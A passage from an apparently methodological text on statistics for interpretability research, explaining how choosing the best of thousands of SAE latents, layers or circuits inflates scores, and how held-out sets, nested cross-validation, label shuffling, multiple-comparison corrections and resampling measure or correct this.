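| Average over all shifted test sets | 0.581 (0.010) | 0.608 (0.011) |

Doubling the training set improved performance by 0.076 on biographies from the same distribution but by only 0.027 on average on the other test sets. The apparent decline on books is within sampling error. A score called energy, which needs no training, averaged 0.684 on the shifted test sets, well above either probe. A researcher who plans to make a claim about names in general would probably gain more from 64 examples spread over several types of entity than from another 64 biographies.

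## Picking the best of thousands of features: how selection inflates scores

Researchers choose an SAE latent by comparing thousands of candidates' scores on labelled examples. Each candidate's measured AUROC is its true AUROC plus a sampling error. The highest-scoring candidate tends to have a positive error, so its measured AUROC is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

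*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives a short proof for classifiers that the winner's measured score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The same argument works for latents. The highest measured score is never below the measured score of the truly best candidate, and that candidate's measured score equals its true value on average. The highest measured score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value.

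### The best of many useless latents

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and none of them is related to the label. With 100 entities per class, each latent's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.041 (from the null variance given earlier). The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.97 standard errors above the mean, so the best latent will have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 3.97 × 0.041 = 0.66. With 25 entities per class, the standard error is 0.082 and the best latent reaches about 0.83.

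The same calculation gives the average score of the best useless candidate for other numbers of candidates. The last row corresponds to 26 layers with 16,384 latents each:

| Candidates | 25 per class | 50 per class | 100 per class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16,384 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
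| 425,984 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Sample size affects the best score more than the number of candidates does. With 100 examples per class, searching 26 layers instead of one raises the best score only from 0.66 to 0.69, while cutting the sample to 25 per class doubles that score's distance from 0.5. An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal this inflation, since for an AUROC of 0.66 with 100 examples per class it runs from 0.59 to 0.74, which excludes the true value of 0.5.

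The table assumes that AUROCs follow a bell curve. The exact distribution has thinner tails, which lowers the 0.83 to about 0.81 but leaves the 0.66 unchanged. The table also assumes that the latents are independent. Two latents that fire on mostly the same names give fewer chances of a lucky score than two unrelated ones. If the AUROCs of every pair of latents had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 16,384 would average 0.61 instead of 0.66.

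The third assumption, that latents take continuous values, is the least realistic. A latent that fires on 4 of 200 names can't have an AUROC above 0.52, even if all four names belong to the same class, because it ties on every pair where it fires on neither name. If all 16,384 latents fired on 20 of the 200 names, the best would reach about 0.58. In the SAE described earlier, with 50 active latents out of 32,768, the average latent fires on only one input in 655, so most would probably be silent on all 200 names. For a real SAE, 0.66 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical value, and the latents that score highest by chance will mostly be ones that fire often.

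### The best of many useful latents

Selection also inflates the scores of latents with real signal. Suppose 100 latents all have a true AUROC of 0.70. With 50 entities per class, the standard error is 0.052, and the largest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring latent will therefore score about 0.83, but on new entities it will average 0.70.

Usually some latents really are better than others. Suppose the true AUROCs of the 100 latents follow a bell curve around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05:

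| Examples per class | Winner's measured AUROC | Winner's true AUROC | True AUROC of the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.881 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| 500 | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.825 |

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, distinguishes several definitions of the winner's curse. One compares the winner's score with its own true value, a gap of 0.094 in the first row. Another compares it with the true value of the best candidate, a gap of 0.056. Someone who plans to use the chosen latent needs the first comparison. The chosen latent's true value is also 0.038 below that of the best latent, and correcting the score cannot recover this loss.

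In the second row, the score is only 0.013 too high, because the differences between latents are large compared with the sampling error. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in online experiments, where the bias grows with sampling variability and shrinks as the true effect grows.

### Layers, token positions and settings

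Researchers also choose a layer, a token position, a type of probe and a penalty strength, and the numbers of options multiply. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a search over layers, four ways of combining tokens and three penalty strengths. In a model with 32 layers, that search would cover up to 384 combinations.

Such combinations are much more alike than SAE latents, since neighbouring layers contain similar information. With 50 examples per class, the best of 26 useless layers would have an average AUROC of 0.61 if the layers were independent, but only 0.54 if their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) estimated accuracy without this selection bias by dividing the query words into three folds, choosing the layer with the best accuracy on two of them, and scoring it on the third.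 The accuracy of the best of 12 layers exceeded this estimate by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

The bias can be larger when the options differ more. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) shuffled the labels on gene measurements from cancer studies, then applied 124 variants of ten common classification methods. In the typical shuffle, the best variant had an error rate of 31% on colon cancer data and 41% on prostate cancer data. The 31% should be compared with 35% rather than 50%, because 40 of the 62 colon samples are tumours and always predicting a tumour gives an error rate of 35%. The prostate classes are almost equal in size, and the best variant beat chance there by about eight percentage points.

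Choosing a layer is riskiest when one class has very few examples. *PRISM* (2026) reports probes for unsafe actions by three models that use tools. The researchers selected each model's layer by balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for the two classes, on 2,560 responses per model. For Qwen, only two responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios. Recall for the unsafe class, which made up half of the selection score, could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *PRISM* warns that these scores don't account for choosing the best of many layers. The researchers kept the final test data out of the selection.

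### Selection in the known/unknown entity study

Ferrando and colleagues calculated separation scores on the training half of their entities and searched every latent in every layer for the highest score. This selection could have inflated the scores, and the paper does not correct for it. How much this matters depends on how high a score chance alone could produce.

The number of known and unknown entities of each type is unpublished, so this example assumes the training half had 500 of each. The separation score of a useless latent that fires on half of all names then has a standard error of 0.032, which is the worst case because latents that fire more or less often vary less. The best of 425,984 such latents would score about 0.15 on a single entity type. Ferrando and colleagues describe the training scores of some latents as high. A score close to 1 would be far higher than selection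 alone produces, since the latent must fire on nearly all of one class and almost none of the other.

The researchers also ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types, so an uninformative latent would have to score well by chance on four separate sets of entities. This lowers the highest score expected by chance from 4.7 standard errors to about 1.8, or from 0.15 to 0.06. If the smaller class had only 50 entities for every type, that score would still be about 0.13. Che and Li's held-out AUROCs, 0.874 and 0.745, would correspond to separation scores of about 0.75 and 0.49 for on-off latents, so selection can't explain either latent's association with familiarity.

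The exact training scores are less certain. If several latents were nearly as good as the winner, the winner's score is probably a little too high. But the lowest of four noisy scores is too low on average. If a latent's true score were 0.60 on all four types, its lowest measured score would average about 0.57 with 500 entities per class. Both biases are small at this sample size.

The AUROC of 0.732 for telling correct from incorrect answers is not inflated in this way, because Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent on the training set and measured its AUROC on the test set. They also did not search for the best layer, since they used an SAE for only one of that model's 18 layers, the 13th. They set the cut-off for the latent's F1 score of 72 on the validation set.

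### A separate test set

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of entities and measure its AUROC on another. Selection does not inflate the score on the new entities, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid again. The drawback is that neither step can use all the data. If a researcher with 100 entities per class uses half for each step, the interval at an AUROC of 0.75 widens from ±0.067 to ±0.096. The best of 16,384 useless latents also scores 0.73 on the selection half, up from 0.66 on the full set, so a useless latent is more likely to beat a good one.

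Large studies have enough data to select features on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose latents on 7,063 prompts and made all their measurements on another 1,755. They then tested whether latents chosen for their association with an answer also affect that answer. In one example, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this example after seeing the overall results. Examples in papers are also selected, and few papers describe how.

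The code-security study chose its settings by cross-validation and then scored them on 152 separate samples. If half of these are positive, an AUROC of 0.80 has a confidence interval of ±0.07, which is too wide to rank the study's five models unless their scores are far apart.

When the training and test data come from different sources, choosing a layer on the training data uses no test examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set, using a difference of means, and kept the evaluation sets for the final scores.

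A test set protects against selection bias only if researchers don't use it to make any choices. A researcher who tries a second latent because the first did poorly on the test set has started selecting on the test set.

### Nested cross-validation

Small studies may have too few examples to set any aside. Ordinary cross-validation still gives an inflated score if the researcher runs it for every candidate and reports the best result. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets with 20 examples per class and 6,000 features, none of them related to the class. They tuned two settings of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to minimise the leave-one-out error. On 38% of the datasets, the lowest error was below 30%, although the classifiers did no better than chance on new data. They reselected the classifier's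 three features each time they held out an example, so this bias came entirely from tuning the two settings.

Using all the data to choose the features before cross-validation is worse. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which this produced error rates close to zero on pure noise. In an SAE study, the equivalent mistake is to rank the latents on all 100 entities and then cross-validate a probe on the top ten.

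Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search inside each fold:

1. Hold out one fold of entities.
2. Using only the other folds, compare all latents, layers and settings, with a second round of cross-validation if necessary, and choose the best.
3. Score that choice on the held-out fold.
4. Repeat for every fold and average the scores.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, this method gave an error estimate very close to the true error, both on pure noise and when ten of the 6,000 features were informative. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had described it earlier under another name.

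Cross-validation tests each entity once, so it needs no extra data. With five folds, each search uses 80% of the entities, and the whole process takes five times as much computing. The search may select different latents in different folds, so the result describes the search procedure rather than any one latent. As with any cross-validated score, correlated errors make its uncertainty hard to estimate.

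*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that nested cross-validation made little difference to the scores of its probes for correct answers, and concludes that selection did not inflate its results. The AUROC was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without for Qwen2-7B, and 0.788 with nesting and 0.761 without for GPT-2 Large. However, the nested version chose among ten probe sizes, while the ordinary version always used size eight. The comparison would show selection bias only if the researchers had chosen eight by looking at these same scores. The AUROCs also have uncertainties of about 0.04 to 0.05, so a bias of 0.02 could have gone unnoticed.

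Another approach corrects the winner's interval using the same data. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) developed an interval that remains valid after selection, however the candidates are correlated, and adapts to the amount of selection bias.

### Shuffling the labels and recording the maximum

A researcher can also measure directly how high the best latent would score by chance. The method is standard in brain imaging, where each scan provides thousands of measurements:

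1. Shuffle the labels of the entities and leave their activations unchanged.
2. Compute the AUROC of every latent with the shuffled labels, and record only the highest.
3. Repeat this B times.
4. Count how many of the recorded values are at least as high as the real winner's AUROC, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

The resulting p-value accounts for the whole search. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest value passes the threshold, so only the distribution of the highest value is needed. Each entity keeps its full set of activations, so the shuffled data have the same correlations between latents and the same zeros as the real data, and the test doesn't need to assume independence or continuous values. The value that 5% of the recorded maxima exceed is a threshold for every latent, not only the highest-scoring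 one, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes.

The method needs no extra examples and little computation. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding patterns in nucleotide sequences, ranks the examples once for each feature, then computes the AUROCs for 100,000 shuffles in a single matrix product. For 200 entities, 16,384 latents and 1,000 shuffles, that would take about 3.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

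SeqMaestro records the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest AUROC. This is useful for SAE latents because an AUROC of 0.58 is unremarkable for a latent that fires on half of the names but very unusual for one that fires on a tenth of them. If a researcher records the highest AUROC, the frequently firing latents set the threshold for all the others.

The shuffles must repeat every choice the researcher made. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples, chose the penalty by nested cross-validation, and reran the whole procedure on 200 shuffles for each layer, but it tested each layer separately. If there were 20 layers, about one would still pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. Correcting for 20 tests would require a p-value of 0.0025, but the smallest possible with 200 shuffles is 1/201, or about 0.005. Recording the best layer's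 score in each shuffle would solve both problems with the same 200 shuffles.

The shuffles also have to use the statistic that produced the ranking. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the mean activation of every latent on two sets of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55, while the largest in each of 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and ranged from 0.60 to 3.34, so some latents clearly distinguish the two sets. But the researchers ranked the latents by z-score, and they report that z-scores tended to be larger with shuffled labels than with real ones, so the test doesn't support that ranking. The top-ranked latent still had a raw difference of 11.87, well above the shuffled range.

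Shuffling shows only that a result is unlikely to be chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. The paper runs a similar test on a randomly initialised BERT model, using 300 film reviews. Some combinations of layer and principal component correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, as some will when many are tested without a correction.

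The paper's sentiment result is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained sentiment probes on the real BERT and on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the real model scored well above chance, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. The words themselves indicate sentiment, and a random network preserves some of that information. A study of known and unknown names could have the same problem, since rare spellings would still be detectable after randomisation. Rerunning the study on a randomised model addresses this problem, whereas correcting for multiple comparisons does not.

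### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents and a 5% level, each latent needs a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million. In a two-sided test, that is 4.67 standard errors from 0.5 instead of 1.96:

| Examples per class | AUROC needed, one latent tested | AUROC needed, 16,384 tested | True AUROC detected 80% of the time |
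|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The last column refers to the corrected test. Detecting a latent with a true AUROC of 0.65 takes about 220 examples per class, compared with 57 for a latent named in advance. Searching all 26 layers raises the 220 to about 275. A researcher who chooses one latent on a first set of entities and tests only that latent on a second set needs no correction, so 57 examples per class are enough for the second set if the chosen latent has a true AUROC of at least 0.65.

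The Bonferroni correction is valid however the latents are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when many of them are. It also counts latents that fire too rarely to pass. With 100 names per class, a latent that fires on fewer than 19 of the 200 names can't reach the required p-value, even if those names are all in one class. A researcher can discard these latents before looking at the labels. If 1,000 latents remain, the required AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.67.

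False-discovery control is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected latents, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The latent with that p-value and all those ranked before it pass. If 100 of 16,384 latents pass, the p-value limit is 0.0003, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65 with 100 examples per class, and about five of the 100 latents may be false positives. *VFUSE* (2026) applies this procedure to the AUROCs of 12,288 SAE features from protein models.

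Neither correction changes the scores of the latents that pass. With 100 per class, a latent with a true AUROC of 0.65 passes the Bonferroni threshold only if it scores at least 0.69 by chance, so getting an unbiased estimate still requires testing on new entities or correcting the score itself.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations as the originals but no connection to the labels. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression to both and kept the latents whose weights exceeded those of their copies by a wide enough margin. The number of copies whose weights exceeded those of their originals by the same margin gives an estimate of how many selected latents are false. In a test of sentiment on 4,096 sentences, 129 of the 512 most active latents in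 a small model passed at a false-discovery rate of 10%.

The method needs more examples than latents, which is why Enkhbayar tested only 512 of 32,768. It also assumes that the latents follow a normal distribution, which fits poorly because their values are often zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested latents are noise, but a latent may also fail because the test lacks power or because another latent carries the same information.

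Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the selected and rejected latents, on the statistic used to select them, as evidence that the selected latents are clearly distinct. Any selection on a statistic produces such a gap in it. If the statistics were random draws from a single bell curve, the top quarter would differ from the rest by a d of about 2.7.

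## Resampling studies: whether the same features come out on top again

A test on new entities gives a fair estimate of the chosen latent's AUROC, but it can't show whether the same latent would rank first in another sample. Researchers check this by drawing the examples again, rerunning the whole ranking and comparing the results.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

The Jaccard index compares two lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists that share five latents contain 15 different latents, so their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33. With eight shared latents it is 0.67, and with nine it is 0.82.

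Some overlap occurs by chance, especially when there are few candidates. Two random lists of k items out of N have an expected Jaccard index of about k/(2N − k). For top-ten lists from 239 latents, that is 10/468, or 0.021. Lift is the observed Jaccard index divided by this expected value, so a lift of 1 means chance agreement. In the 239-latent example, five shared latents give a lift of 15.6. Lift can be high even when the lists have little in common. With 16,384 candidates, two top-ten lists that share a single latent have a lift of 172.

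The intraclass correlation (ICC) uses the scores themselves to estimate how much of their variance comes from lasting differences between latents. The formula is the one given earlier for repeated prompts about an entity, with latents in place of entities and repeated draws in place of prompts. If three latents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one draw and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in the next, the ICC is 0.88. If the second set of scores is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the ICC is zero, although the order of the latents is the same, because this version of the ICC counts a shift that affects every latent equally as disagreement.

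A latent's inclusion rate is the share of bootstrap resamples in which it ranks in the top k. Suppose a latent has a measured AUROC of 0.80 with 100 examples per class, and the cut-off for the top ten stays near 0.78. The standard error of the AUROC is 0.031, so the latent ranks in the top ten in about 74% of resamples.

Scores from bootstrap redraws are more alike than scores from new studies would be, because the redraws all come from the same sample and share its chance errors. If s² is the variance of the latents' true AUROCs and e² is the sampling variance, the scores from two new studies have a correlation of s²/(s² + e²). For two bootstrap redraws of one sample, the correlation is about (s² + e²)/(s² + 2e²). When all the latents are equally good, the correlation is 0 between new studies but still about 0.5 between redraws. A high inclusion rate is therefore weaker evidence than it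 seems that a latent would come out on top again in a new study.

### How often close latents swap places

If two latents have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives standard errors of 0.031 and 0.030 with 100 examples per class. If the two measured AUROCs are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard error of 0.043, more than twice the true gap of 0.02. The weaker latent then scores higher in 32% of samples, and two separate studies of this size would rank the latents in opposite orders 44% of the time.

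Scoring both latents on the same entities usually makes their errors correlated, which helps:

| Examples per class | Wrong order, uncorrelated errors | Wrong order, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 32% |
| 100 | 32% | 26% |
| 200 | 26% | 18% |
| 500 | 15% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 2% |

Reducing the risk to 5% takes about 1,260 examples per class in the uncorrelated case and about 630 with a correlation of 0.5.

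A real ranking has many such pairs. The previous section used 100 latents whose true AUROCs follow a bell curve around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If two studies of equal size each list their ten best latents, the expected agreement is roughly:

| Examples per class | ICC | Latents on both top-ten lists |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 6.9 |
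| 1,000 | 0.95 | 7.8 |

Even at 500 per class, with an ICC that most guidelines would call excellent, about three of the ten latents change.

Cancer researchers ran into this problem two decades ago, when several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted the outcome of breast cancer, and the lists had very few genes in common. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list for predicting outcome in cancer*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients each for two lists to share half their genes.

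The model above gives a similar number when the candidates are close together. If the true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes about 150 examples per class for half of the top ten features to repeat. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it takes 25 times as many, or about 3,700. No fixed sample size therefore guarantees a repeatable list, so a researcher has to estimate how far apart the candidates' true AUROCs are.

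### A stable ranking with an unstable winner

Researchers often compare two rankings using a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 when the orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation can be high even if the top-ranked item keeps changing. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 differently worded prompts for the same task by their accuracy on five random subsets of a benchmark, with 50, 100 or 200 questions in each subset. They then compared all ten pairs of rankings.

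For the small model Phi-3-mini on school mathematics problems, prompt rankings from different subsets of 200 questions had an average rank correlation of 0.91, but the same prompt came first in only two of the ten pairs of subsets. For Mistral 7B on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a different prompt came first in each of the five subsets of 200 questions, and the rank correlation was 0.60.

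Du and colleagues explain that the clearly bad prompts stay at the bottom, which keeps the correlation high, while the good ones have similar accuracies and trade places. At an accuracy of 36%, the standard error with 200 questions is 3.4 percentage points, so small gaps between the leading prompts could be due to chance. Five subsets give only ten pairs, too few to measure the agreement precisely. For Mistral on the mathematics problems, the share of pairs with the same top prompt went from 30% to 60% to 20% as the subsets grew, while the rank correlation rose steadily.

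They also tested a more cautious rule, which subtracts one standard error from each prompt's average accuracy before choosing the best. They report that on the mathematics problems it consistently matched or improved on the plain average, but in their results table it did better in three of nine comparisons, equally well in four and worse in two. Penalising variable prompts can't help much when several prompts are too close in quality for the data to separate them.

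If the top-ranked latent changes between resamples, how much that matters depends on what the latent is used for. In the earlier example, using the second-best latent as a detector lowers AUROC by only 0.02. The choice matters more when claiming that one particular latent is the model's signal for unfamiliar names, because the claim is false if it names the wrong latent. In one steering test by Ferrando and colleagues, the top-ranked latent did worse than another from the top three.

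### Redrawing ten examples per latent

Some rankings have nothing to do with labelled entities. To find out which latents are easy to interpret, researchers show a language model some text on which a latent fires, ask it to describe what the text has in common, and have a second model test the description on other text. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how repeatable the resulting scores are. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, and calculated four scores:

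- Simulation is the correlation between the latent's actual activations and those that the second model predicts from the description.
- Detection is the AUROC for telling text on which the latent fires from random text.
- Fuzzing is similar, but the second model judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that the description fits.
- Purity measures whether the text with the strongest activations matches the description better than other text does.

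In the redrawing experiment, they collected the 100 sequences with the highest activations for each latent. They drew ten of these at random, produced a description and its scores, and did this five times. The experiment covered 239 latents in Pythia and 159 in Apertus. The numbers of shared latents below are calculated from the published lifts:

| Score | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Shared in top ten, Pythia | Shared in top ten, Apertus |
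|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists from two draws shared about one latent or fewer. Lifts ranged from 0.82 to 2.22, so some were at or below chance and others slightly above it. Fuzzing did best, with two or three shared latents out of ten, but that is still poor agreement.

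Van der Ben and colleagues say that stable average scores hide this instability. The averages were stable for fuzzing and for detection, whose average over all Pythia latents stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but not for the other two scores. For Pythia, the average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 latents and independent draws, these averages should differ by only a few hundredths.

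The averages for Apertus were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, almost the same as those for Pythia. Two unrelated models are unlikely to produce matching fluctuations by chance. One possible cause is a shared random seed that selected the same positions in the ranked pool of 100 for every latent, so that one draw had mostly strong activations and another had weaker ones.

Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing the order of the latents, as in the three-latent example. It can also make the ICC negative, which the paper interprets as rankings less consistent than chance. Estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, the ICC without the shift is about 0.12 for both simulation and purity in Pythia, and about 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity in Apertus. These values are still very low, and a common shift can't explain the poor overlap between the top-ten lists.

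The paper recommends a stability check that requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2. The lift threshold is too lenient, because for top-ten lists from 239 latents, a lift of 2 means the lists share only 0.8 latents on average.

### How far more examples would help

The detection test scored each latent on just ten sequences where it fired and ten where it did not, with a yes-or-no answer for each, so the AUROC can change only in steps of 0.05. If the second model recognised 22% of the activating sequences and made no false alarms, the AUROC would average 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 from chance alone. The measured scores of all the Pythia latents varied by slightly less than that within each draw, so any real differences between latents must be small compared with the noise.

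Simulation scores may be just as noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a word-by-word comparison, but in their printed prompt they ask for one number per text. A correlation calculated from ten unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the simulation scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35 in each Pythia draw.

For one latent in Pythia, all five draws led to nearly the same description, which mentioned algebraic or mathematical equations. The detection score was 0.65 each time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. When the researchers kept the sequences fixed and only reworded the descriptions, the ICC for simulation was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.93 in Apertus, and two rewordings shared about nine of the top ten latents by detection score. Most of the instability in the simulation and detection scores therefore came from the choice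 of sequences. Fuzzing, however, was also unreliable under rewording, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27.

A standard formula predicts what more examples would do. If one draw has an ICC of r, the average of m independent draws has an ICC of

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For the detection score in Pythia, r is 0.18, and reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws, or 140 activating sequences per latent. In Apertus it would take about 40 draws, or 400 sequences. The fuzzing score would need about 6 draws in Pythia and 16 in Apertus. These are predictions, since the researchers did not test larger draws. The Apertus figures are rough because they depend on a small and uncertain ICC.

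The pool of 100 sequences is too small for some of these numbers, and many latents do not fire often enough to fill it. In a related experiment, 258 Pythia latents fired on at least one of 10,000 short sequences, but only 143 fired on ten or more. If the latents in the redrawing experiment were similar, many of the pools must have been smaller than 100 or included sequences on which the latent barely fired. Getting more examples for a rare latent requires a larger text collection, just as getting more examples of a rare class requires more entities.

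### A top 50 that stayed the same

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses far more data for each comparison and reports a much more stable ranking. The researchers asked three chat models 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates them, and 20 practical ones, such as how to change a tyre. Qwen3-1.7B answered each question 100 times. The researchers divided its answers into 1,633 introspective answers with at least one of eight philosophical words, 367 introspective answers with none of them, and 1,994 practical answers.

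The researchers averaged each latent's activation over each group and ranked about 32,000 latents by how much higher the average was in the first group than in the other two. They then resampled the data 500 times and counted how often each latent ranked in the top 50. They conclude that the top latents are stable for Qwen.

This result fits the theory, since averages over hundreds or thousands of answers have little sampling error, and the largest difference between the groups was bigger than any that 200 shuffles of the labels produced. A top-50 list also allows more movement than a top-ten list or a single winner, so a latent that moves between 5th and 45th place still has an inclusion rate of 100%.

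The stability may not extend to new questions. All 2,000 introspective answers came from 20 questions. Supporting a claim about introspective questions in general would require resampling whole questions, and 20 is a small sample for that.

The claim is also limited to Qwen. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the introspective answers contained the model's typical words, leaving only 47 in the comparison group. If Gemma's activations vary as much as Qwen's, the standard error of that group's average is 2.8 times as large as in Qwen.

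The researchers also used the same chosen words in every redraw. They found that ten words met their criteria for Qwen, and left out "nature" and "universe" as too general. Including those two words would have moved 142 answers, or 39% of the smaller introspective group, into the larger one. The 500 redraws can't show whether that would have changed the top 50.

### Circuits found on redrawn data

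The same question applies to circuits. A model is a network of components joined by edges, and a circuit is a small subset of these edges that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. To measure an edge's importance, researchers replace the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt and observe how much the output changes. They average this effect over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest average effect.

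Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew the prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for the circuit each time. They used a fast approximation of the edge effects called EAP-IG. The tasks were to complete a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned, to identify which person receives something in a story, and to choose a verb form that agrees with its subject. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, and the published results do not list the first task for GPT-2 small:

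| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.42 | 0.33 | not listed |
| Recipient | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When two circuits are the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.33 means that they share half their edges. This overlap is far above chance, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and two random circuits of 20 edges would almost never share one. But if a researcher redrew the prompts, an edge-by-edge description of the circuit would still change substantially.

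Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 redraws. For circuits of equal size, this means about 89% of the edges must match. Only GPT-2 small on verb agreement meets the threshold, and that result needs checking because the same table row lists a divergence of exactly zero between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, even though the two gave different answers on 8% of prompts.

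A single threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. In one comparison, the instruction-tuned Llama model's circuits for the recipient task had between 3 and 12 edges. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit gives a Jaccard index of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold. A circuit with nine or more edges still meets the threshold after one replacement.

Some of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. On the recipient and verb tasks, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. Finding different edges each time is unsurprising if none of the circuits reproduce the behaviour. GPT-2 small on the recipient task is a better test of stability, because its circuits differed from the full model on only 11% of prompts. Their Jaccard index was 0.67, so about a fifth of the edges still changed.

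The effect of a single edge varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a simpler approximation, it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. Two edges whose true effects differ by 10% will then be ranked in the wrong order in about a quarter of samples, if their errors are independent. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to about 1%. More prompts should therefore make the selected edges more repeatable.

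Méloux and colleagues also tested newly generated datasets instead of bootstrap redraws, and the average Jaccard index rose from 0.56 to 0.79. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But new samples of the same size should agree less than bootstrap redraws, for the reason given earlier, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the number or variety of prompts. For the base Llama model on the recipient task, the circuits' disagreement with the full model was 66% in the bootstrap test but only 15% with the new datasets, a difference that is also hard to attribute to sampling.

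### Disagreement that more examples do not remove

All the resampling described so far repeats one procedure on new samples from the same source. With enough examples, that procedure will produce the same list of top features each time unless candidates are exactly tied, but another reasonable procedure may produce a different list.

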